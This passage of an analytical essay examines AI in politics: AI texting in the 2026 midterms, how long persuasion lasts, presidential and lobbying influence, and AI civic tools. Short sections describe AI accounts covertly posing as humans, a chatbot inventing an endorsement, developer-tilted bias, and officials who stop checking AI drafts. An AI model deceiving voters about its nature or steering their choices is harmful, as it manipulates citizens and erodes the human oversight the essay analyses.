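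Campaign groups do run such tests. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports a test of letters that volunteers sent before an earlier race for the same court. Letters from its Social campaign raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points, while those from its Political campaign had an effect of 0.1 points, too small to interpret. Vote Forward designed the test to measure turnout, so it could not show whether the letters changed anyone's choice of candidate. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised test of AI texting in a real campaign.

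Wisconsin offers a rough comparison with human effort. In its *WFP Memo* (2025), the Working Families Party says its canvassers and callers held more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations before the state's 2025 Supreme Court election, out of about 661,000 attempts to reach voters. That is over twice as many conversations as Convos reported a year later, though the 2025 election attracted far more interest.

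| Outreach | Attempts | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1, 2025 | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Convos texts, Wisconsin, 2026 | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political texts, 2026 | 2.5 million messages | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| Working Families Party, Wisconsin, 2025 | 661,000 attempts | 25,600 | 3.9% |

Except for the Meta test, these are the organisations' own counts, and they define attempts and conversations differently. Still, three AI programmes that found voters in different ways each had about one conversation per hundred attempts. Human campaigners had more conversations per attempt, but it took a large field programme to make that many attempts. An AI company can easily send ten times as many texts, as long as there are enough voters who haven't already ignored one.

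### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

By the summer of 2026, several companies were selling AI conversations to campaigns. Usually a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone replies. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Convos's assistant bases its answers on the candidate's biography, policies and events, which the campaign supplies. Convos advises clients to ask a short question instead of sending a long block of text with a link.

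According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026. It had reached about half that number by July. The Vector Political figures in the table come from the same report, in which Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, also said that 5–10% of people reply. That is hard to reconcile with one conversation per hundred messages, but both figures could be right if the firm texted each person several times or if most replies were only a word or two.

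Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting the technology faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, attributed this to Democratic concerns about AI's effects on workers and the environment. For *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, CBS News interviewed Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters anyway. A candidate like Parsi, with little money and few volunteers, has the most to gain from automated help, but a few hundred extra votes are unlikely to matter in such a one-sided race.

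The companies also sell what they learn from voters. KSL reports that Convos tells campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most often. That might be useful even if the conversations persuaded nobody, but the 1% of people who answer a text from a machine may have different concerns from everyone else.

### How long the effects last

The effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot lasted about as well over five weeks as that of the teacher's video. On an average of three questions about what undocumented immigrants should be entitled to, the chatbot retained 57% of its effect and the video retained 56%. On the tuition question alone, both retained about 38%.

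Feelings about political parties returned to normal much faster. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but most of the difference between the groups had gone when 924 of the participants answered again a week later. The researchers had expected this, because people build up such feelings over years and the media reinforce them every day. The same is true of feelings about presidential candidates. Few people hear about tuition rules from one month to the next, so an opinion on tuition may last longer than a preference for a candidate.

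The longest follow-up comes from the study in which AI was more persuasive than debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked all the participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered.

| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
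| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The AI's remaining effect is distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, but the human persuaders' is not. The AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers found no sign that the AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders, which they had thought might happen because its long, quick messages gave people less time to think of objections. They also argue that careless answers, or people telling researchers what they wanted to hear, can't easily explain an effect still visible months later.

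These results suggest that the effects of a conversation fade quickly at first and then level off. If support had kept falling at the rate Chen and colleagues found on the tuition question, no measurable effect would remain after ten months, but the British participants still showed about a seventh of the original effect. The two studies used different models, issues and countries, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how the effects fade.

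Campaigns mainly care about the last few weeks, when less of the effect has time to fade. On these figures, a conversation three weeks before election day might keep half its effect. But late visits from Kalla and Broockman's canvassers persuaded hardly anyone, even at first. AI may meet the same resistance late in a campaign, while the effect of an earlier conversation would have time to fade. Nobody has tested AI on well-informed voters in the final days of a real campaign, so it isn't clear whether its greater supply of facts would help.

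A campaign can avoid the problem by getting people to act at once. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI had no detectable effect on a second decision about donating to Save the Children, four and a half months after the first, but the charity still had the money from the first decision. A voter who fills in a postal ballot straight after a conversation likewise does so before the effect can fade. Campaigns in places with long voting periods could time their messages to arrive with the ballots.

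### Unwanted messages

Many people dislike political texts, no matter who writes them. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she got up to five a day and that they made her "super, super annoyed". She said that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it. Campaigns & Elections reports that many voters now ignore such texts, and that Apple and other companies have introduced filters that keep them out of main inboxes.

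Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that he thought using generative AI to communicate with voters was unethical, and that campaigns that do so should say so immediately. North Dakota and California require this disclosure in the first message. Santalucia said clients were reluctant to talk publicly about their use of AI, partly because they didn't know how the public would react.

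Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make it little less persuasive once a conversation has begun. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI, and the difference in persuasive effect was 0.00 points on a five-point scale. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, says that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI, though he calls this evidence anecdotal and his company sells the product. But Chen and colleagues paid their participants to stay and talk, so the experiment can't show how many voters would delete a text from a machine without answering, which is how dislike of AI would hurt a campaign most.

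Public disapproval doesn't necessarily hurt the campaigns that cause it. In the United States, people who learn that a party has used AI deceptively become more supportive of strict regulation, and even of a ban on developing AI. They don't think significantly less of the party, whether they support it, oppose it or are independent. A party could therefore gain from messages that voters resent, while voters direct their resentment at AI companies.

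### When voters start the conversation

People who come to a chatbot themselves don't need to be recruited. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these exchanges can change their views. With that many users, even a small effect could matter a great deal. If 10% of 150 million voters asked a chatbot about an election, and its answers moved 1% of them towards one candidate, that candidate would gain 150,000 votes. (Both percentages are invented.) The assistant in Wisconsin sent 10,000 replies, so it could not have gained that many votes even if every reply had won one.

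A campaign can't simply buy this influence, because the companies that build chatbots control what they say. In most of the experiments, researchers also told the chatbots to persuade, whereas someone who asks an ordinary chatbot to compare two candidates may get a balanced answer. But chatbots can mislead people without such instructions. Matt Lusty, a campaign consultant in Utah, told KSL that when he asked ChatGPT in 2024 whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for, it recommended a candidate based on a Donald Trump endorsement that the candidate didn't have. KSL also describes research in which models with a built-in partisan bias changed the opinions of people on both sides.

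Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Giving both sides equal access to the same chatbot would not protect the side it disfavored. Anyone could look for bias by asking the model the same question many times and publishing the answers, but a slight bias in its choice of facts would be harder to prove than a refusal to discuss one candidate.

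Developers can also design chatbots to make voters think for themselves. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for people deciding how to vote on ballot measures. In one mode it argues against the user's position, and in another it asks what values lie behind that position and what would change the user's mind. The team has begun an experiment to compare the chatbot's modes with information from other sources.

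### Talking more than once

Nearly all the experiments measured the effect of a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may depend on how often people talk with it, since little of its persuasive advantage over people lasts for months. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and feel attached to them, but note that keeping people engaged for that long would be expensive.

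Repetition by itself might achieve less than expected. Suppose a voter talks with a campaign's AI once a month, each conversation adds 13 points, and 38% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. After six months the total would be about 21 points, with 13 from the last conversation and only about 8 from the first five combined. Repetition would achieve more only if each conversation made the next one more persuasive, perhaps by building trust, or if the effects lasted longer with repetition.

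It would also need the same person to reply six times. Convos lets anyone who has received a text write back at any point in the campaign, but a voter who keeps returning to a candidate's assistant is probably already a supporter. Ordinary chatbots are better placed because people use them daily for other things and may bring up politics in passing.

### Covert accounts

An organisation that expects people to ignore its chatbot could pretend the chatbot is a person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with members of the public. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, including posts in political forums.

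Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not it claimed to be human, so deception would mainly help get a reply. Someone who deletes a campaign text might argue for an hour with a stranger who seems to live in the same town. Reaching many people this way takes many convincing accounts, which platforms and journalists try to find. An exposed operation would lose its audience and could embarrass the candidate it was meant to help.

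Covert accounts can also influence people who never reply to them. In the 2025 British experiments, a short message written by GPT-4o had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with it. If 1% of people would have the conversation and 10% would read a post to the end, the post would have seven times the total effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media could therefore be more cost-effective than chatbots. But the British participants had agreed to read the message, and someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for only two seconds.

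### When both sides use it

Convos wants to work with over a hundred campaigns, and any candidate can hire a similar company, so a campaign that uses AI texting will probably soon face an opponent that does too. If both sides persuade equally well, their gains cancel out. A lead in adopting AI, like the one Republicans reportedly had in 2026, would help most in a local race where the other candidate couldn't afford to respond.

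Competition would also reduce the number of people each side could reach. Two assistants texting the same undecided voters would split the few willing to reply, and some of those would stop replying to either. Better models wouldn't solve this, because voters decide whether to answer before they see what the model can do.

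## Political power that does not come from persuading voters

Presidents bargain with legislators, lobbyists try to change laws, and governments decide when to cut taxes. If skill matters little in politics generally, the most able people should do little better than ordinary people at these tasks too. But if skill matters a lot in these tasks, an AI could be politically powerful even if it were a mediocre campaigner.

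### Presidents and public opinion

In *On Deaf Ears* (2003), the political scientist George Edwards used hundreds of polls and found that recent presidents usually hadn't changed public opinion on their main policies. According to the blog post *Clinton and Health Care* (2012), the hard cases for his argument were Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, who were seen as effective communicators and easily won re-election.

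Edwards (2020), in *The Potential for Presidential Leadership*, reports that public opinion typically moved away from Ronald Reagan's and Barack Obama's positions after they tried to win people over. Reagan often spoke on television about the threat of communism in Central America, hoping to win support for the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. He complained in his memoirs that a surprising number of Americans didn't know where Nicaragua was. Obama's health care law still lacked majority support six years after it passed.

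Edwards thinks presidents fail because they can't hold the public's attention, depend on the press to pass on their message, and face organised opponents who reply. People are also wary of change because they dislike losing what they have. He cites research that found opinion usually moves against the president, because Democrats' policies are more liberal than a moderate public wants and Republicans' are more conservative.

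But polls can't isolate the effect of a president's speeches. Presidents often campaign hardest for policies that are in trouble, while their opponents campaign against those policies. If support falls from 48% to 45%, it might have fallen to 40% without the speeches. The polls show that presidents seldom win over the public, but their speeches may still have some effect that the other side cancels out.

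Edwards also warns against assuming that someone who can win an election can sell a policy. Voters have to choose between a few candidates, and one of them always wins, but the public and Congress can defeat a president's plan by doing nothing.

### Bargaining with Congress

Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that "presidential power is the power to persuade". Presidents share their powers with people who have their own interests and supporters, so they can seldom just give orders. In Neustadt's account, power therefore depended more on personal politics than on formal authority (Edwards 2004, *Richard E. Neustadt*). On that view, greater skill should give a president much more power.

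Robert Caro's biographies portray Lyndon Johnson as a master of this kind of politics. In 1957, when Johnson led the Democrats in the Senate, southern senators opposed a civil rights bill. According to History News Network's summary of Caro's account, Johnson arranged a deal in which western senators would vote to remove parts of the bill that the South couldn't accept, and southerners would in return vote to pay for a dam at Hells Canyon.

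When Johnson became president in 1963, another civil rights bill was stuck in a House committee whose chairman refused to schedule hearings. Johnson backed a discharge petition, which lets a majority of House members force a committee to release a bill. In an interview for PBS NewsHour's *LBJ the Transformation of a Legislative Genius*, Caro gives this as an example of Johnson's genius.

The journalist Clay Risen disagrees. In The New Republic's *The Shrinking of Lyndon Johnson* (2014), he writes that the petition was a lost cause and that quiet negotiations between the parties freed the bill. Its supporters then had to end a filibuster, in which opponents block a vote by talking. Risen says Johnson won over one senator for this, Carl Hayden of Arizona, who agreed only to stay away. But he credits Johnson with getting a tax cut through the Senate first, so that southerners couldn't delay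 it as leverage against the bill.

One bill can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how it would have fared under a less able president. So Edwards compares how the same presidents did in good and bad conditions. In 1933, during a banking crisis, the House passed Franklin Roosevelt's banking bill after 38 minutes of debate, with only one copy in the chamber. By the late 1930s, Roosevelt and Congress were deadlocked. Johnson's success rate with Congress was 88% in 1964 and 93% in 1965, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The First Year*. After the Democrats lost 47 House seats in 1966, he had a much harder time passing bills, although he was as skilled and determined as before.

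These comparisons show that circumstances matter greatly, but a clumsier president might still have wasted the majorities of 1965. Comparing different presidents in similar circumstances is more informative. In *Placing Presidential-Congressional Relations in Context*, Cohen, Bond and Fleisher (2013) calculated presidents' yearly success rate from 1953 to 2010 on votes where at least 20% of members opposed the president.

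| President's advantage | Extra votes won, House | Extra votes won, Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Own party controls the chamber | about 34 points | about 20 points |
| First year in office | no clear effect | 8–10 points |
| Public approval 10 points higher | no clear effect | about 2.5 points |

Cohen and colleagues find that party control and the degree of conflict between the parties account for more than 80% of the variation in presidents' success in the House. Their model accounts for about 56% in the Senate, which leaves more room for skill, though they think the growing use of the filibuster is a better explanation. They also describe an earlier study of ten presidents, which found that Johnson and Reagan did no better than their circumstances predicted, and that Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter, whom many considered poor at dealing with Congress, did no worse.

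The part of a president's success that circumstances don't explain is also a poor measure of skill. *What Can Sabermetrics Tell Us about Presidential Success?* (Teodoro and Bond, 2017) used two methods to predict presidents' success rates, one borrowed from baseball. Both were about 90% accurate, but they gave different results for who had beaten expectations. No president did so consistently under one method, while Republicans outperformed Democrats under the other. If the unexplained differences mainly reflected skill, both methods should have identified the same presidents.

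These results fit the conclusion of *At the Margins* (Edwards, 1989) that presidents have marginal influence on policymaking in Congress. Most members have already decided how to vote because of their party, beliefs and constituents, so a president can hope to convert only a few.

However, a few votes can be enough to change the outcome. Three extra senators make no difference to a bill that would pass by 70 votes to 30, but they would pass one that would otherwise fail by 49 to 51. Edwards says the White House saves the president's personal appeals for the last few votes on important bills. A skilled negotiator could therefore have a large effect on the law even if they raised the average success rate only slightly.

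Success rates also leave out bills that never reach a vote. In *Pushing the Agenda*, Beckmann (2012) studied how presidents shape the agenda early on and how they lobby before the final vote. He concluded that their influence is often substantial and that scholars have largely underestimated it. A president who wins nine of ten modest requests has a higher success rate than one who wins five of ten ambitious ones. Edwards himself found that only 41% of 287 potentially significant presidential proposals became law, according to Government Executive (2016).

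Edwards does think one kind of skill matters: recognising what is already possible. In 1933 Roosevelt planned to ask Congress for three measures and then send it home. When he saw how readily Congress passed the first, he kept it in session and got 15 major laws. Four years later he misjudged the mood, tried to add sympathetic judges to the Supreme Court, and failed. An AI adviser that was good at predicting which bills could pass might help a president more than one that wrote better speeches, and its predictions would be easy to check.

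### Lobbying and the status quo

Studies of lobbying tend to focus on famous cases, which are unlikely to be typical. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by choosing issues at random. They drew organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file with the federal government, giving more active organisations a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years.

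*Lobbying and Policy Change* identified 214 "sides", or sets of people who wanted the same outcome. An issue usually had two, one that wanted a change and one that didn't. Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, according to the publisher's summary, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending the existing policy.

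In *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), an earlier paper from the same project, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues directly compared the sides on each issue. The richer side got what it wanted in 45% to 56% of cases, depending on how the researchers measured resources. They argue that if money bought influence, the split should be more like 80–20, or at least 60–40.

The evidence is strong against the richer side winning 80% of the time, but weak against it winning 60%. The comparison was possible on at most 65 issues, so a true rate of 60% could easily appear as 50% by chance. Explaining less than 5% of the difference in outcomes also sounds less impressive than it is. If the richer side won 61% of the time and the poorer side 39%, an advantage most organisations would pay a lot for, knowing which side was richer would explain just under 5% of the variation in who won.

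Leech and colleagues give several reasons why resources seem to matter so little. When one side brings in powerful allies, the other often does too, much as rival campaigns do. Rich and poor groups also work together. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to make the cause more sympathetic to the public. Allies win or lose together, so a rich group can't have a better record than the poor groups on its side. Existing policy also reflects the lobbying of earlier decades, so a wealthy industry may be spending its money to keep what it won long ago.

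The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that the total resources on each side can cancel out while a small, established group of organisations still influences which policies pass. Leech and colleagues also acknowledge that many issues never come up, and a study of what lobbyists are working on can't measure the power to keep a subject off the agenda.

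None of this measures skill directly, because a large budget doesn't guarantee good lobbying. But the telephone tax shows the obstacles a skilled lobbyist faces. Congress introduced the tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Almost 100 groups wanted to abolish it, no organised group defended it, and only two House members voted to keep it. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next session, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone. The government stopped collecting most of the tax six years later, after several courts had ruled against part of it.

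AI can write briefing papers and draft bills at almost no cost, but the Senate will still have the same number of days to consider them. If every group can produce ten times as many proposals, legislators will ignore a larger share of them. AI may help opponents of change more than supporters of it because, as Edwards points out, supporters have to win at every stage of the process and opponents at only one.

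### When leaders die in office

Presidents can also use power without persuading anyone, for example by ordering government agencies to act. Waterman (2024), in *The initiator or responder in chief?*, points out that persuasion has become much harder since the 1960s while presidential power has grown, which is puzzling if that power is mainly the power to persuade.

A leader's effect in office is hard to measure because leaders often change for reasons connected with the economy. Voters remove governments in recessions and generals overthrow them in crises, so if growth then recovers, the new leader may deserve no credit. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

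Jones and Olken compared each country's average growth in the five years before a leader's death with its growth in the five years after, and tested whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction. The average change across all the deaths would not have been informative, because some successors are better and some worse. If one death raised growth by three points and another lowered it by three, the average would be zero even though both leaders had mattered a great deal.

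"Do Leaders Matter? National Leadership and Growth Since World War II" estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially those without political parties or a legislature, and there was no clear effect in democracies.

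The most likely explanation is that autocrats face fewer constraints. A prime minister has to get any plan, foolish or brilliant, past colleagues, a parliament and courts. Succession may also matter, because when a democratic leader dies, the same party often chooses a replacement with similar policies, so less changes.

These results show that it matters who holds power, but they don't show that the leader's intelligence is the reason. China's economy grew much faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but few people would say that Mao was less clever than his successors. He had different aims and beliefs about the economy. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that individuals can make little difference in politics. How much difference a leader makes depends on how much authority they have.

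### Timing the economy to suit elections

Governments have some influence over economic growth, one of the fundamentals that predict elections. In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus showed how a government could exploit voters with short memories by stimulating the economy to reduce unemployment before an election and dealing with the resulting inflation afterwards. Before the 1972 election, Richard Nixon privately pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to make borrowing cheaper.

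Hibbs's equation predicts that a president who raised income growth by one percentage point in the year before the election quarter would gain about 1.5 points of vote share, with a plausible range of roughly 0.9 to 2. That is about three times the largest effect of television advertising in presidential races, so an economic adviser who could reliably produce that growth would be more useful than any advertising consultant.

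Governments don't seem to win votes reliably by spending more before an election. The economists Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found in 2005 that budget deficits tend to grow in election years, but that new democracies account for the whole pattern. In a later study they found no evidence that larger deficits help governments win re-election, and voters in developed countries seemed to punish governments for them. Voters and journalists with long experience of elections may recognise a pre-election giveaway as an attempt to win votes.

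There are practical obstacles too. A tax cut or a lower interest rate can take a year or more to affect the economy, Congress controls the budget, and most rich countries have made their central banks more independent since Nixon's time. Better forecasts would help with the delay, but a president would still need Congress or the central bank to agree. An AI that found ways to make the economy grow faster throughout a president's term would also win the president votes, but voters would then be rewarding good government.

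### Hall's "political superintelligence"

Andrew Hall, whose work on extremist candidates showed how much a party's choice of nominee can matter, thinks AI's greatest political benefits could come from helping people govern themselves. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall (2026) uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand problems, weigh choices and act on them. He doesn't expect AI to solve politics, because many disputes come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo".

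Hall begins his case with information, citing a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg which found that voters knew more about their members of Congress, and the members worked harder, where newspapers covered them more closely. Few people have time to follow a city council or a school board. An AI could follow such bodies for each citizen, point out decisions that affect that person, track what representatives do between elections, and apply for benefits the person is entitled to. It could also help officials analyse data and draft laws. A member of Congress told Hall that he already finds Anthropic's Claude invaluable for outlining legislation.

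These uses of AI don't cancel out the way the efforts of rival campaigns do. If supporters of both parties can see what the council is doing, the council has more reason to behave well, so gains from monitoring could last even when everyone has the same technology.

Hall's own experiments show that AI systems still have serious weaknesses. Systems that advised shareholders how to vote matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse their advice. In Japan, models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models had access to the party's website but to very little from established newspapers or other parties. When Hall gave AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing else.

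He also worries about who controls these assistants. A citizen might ask one to file a complaint against the company that built it, and the company could alter how it responds. Hall wants technical and legal guarantees that an assistant works for its user, but he acknowledges that companies have little incentive to give up control. (He advises Meta and two other firms in technology, and says he writes independently of them.)

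Even an excellent assistant can only recommend. A council can ignore a perfect analysis of its budget, and a citizen who learns of a bad decision still has to vote, complain or sue. In *Import AI 451*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responds to Hall that the value of such a system depends on how it connects with people and institutions, including whether they can check what it does and who supervises it. His point is close to Patel's, that power comes from authority and trust.

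People can also hand over authority gradually, without deciding to. An official who at first checks every draft an AI writes may stop checking after a hundred good ones, and whoever controls the AI then has some of that official's power. In a democracy, other officials, courts and opponents with their own AI advisers would limit the damage. An autocrat who came to rely on an AI adviser could turn its advice into policy with far less resistance, whether the advice was good or bad.
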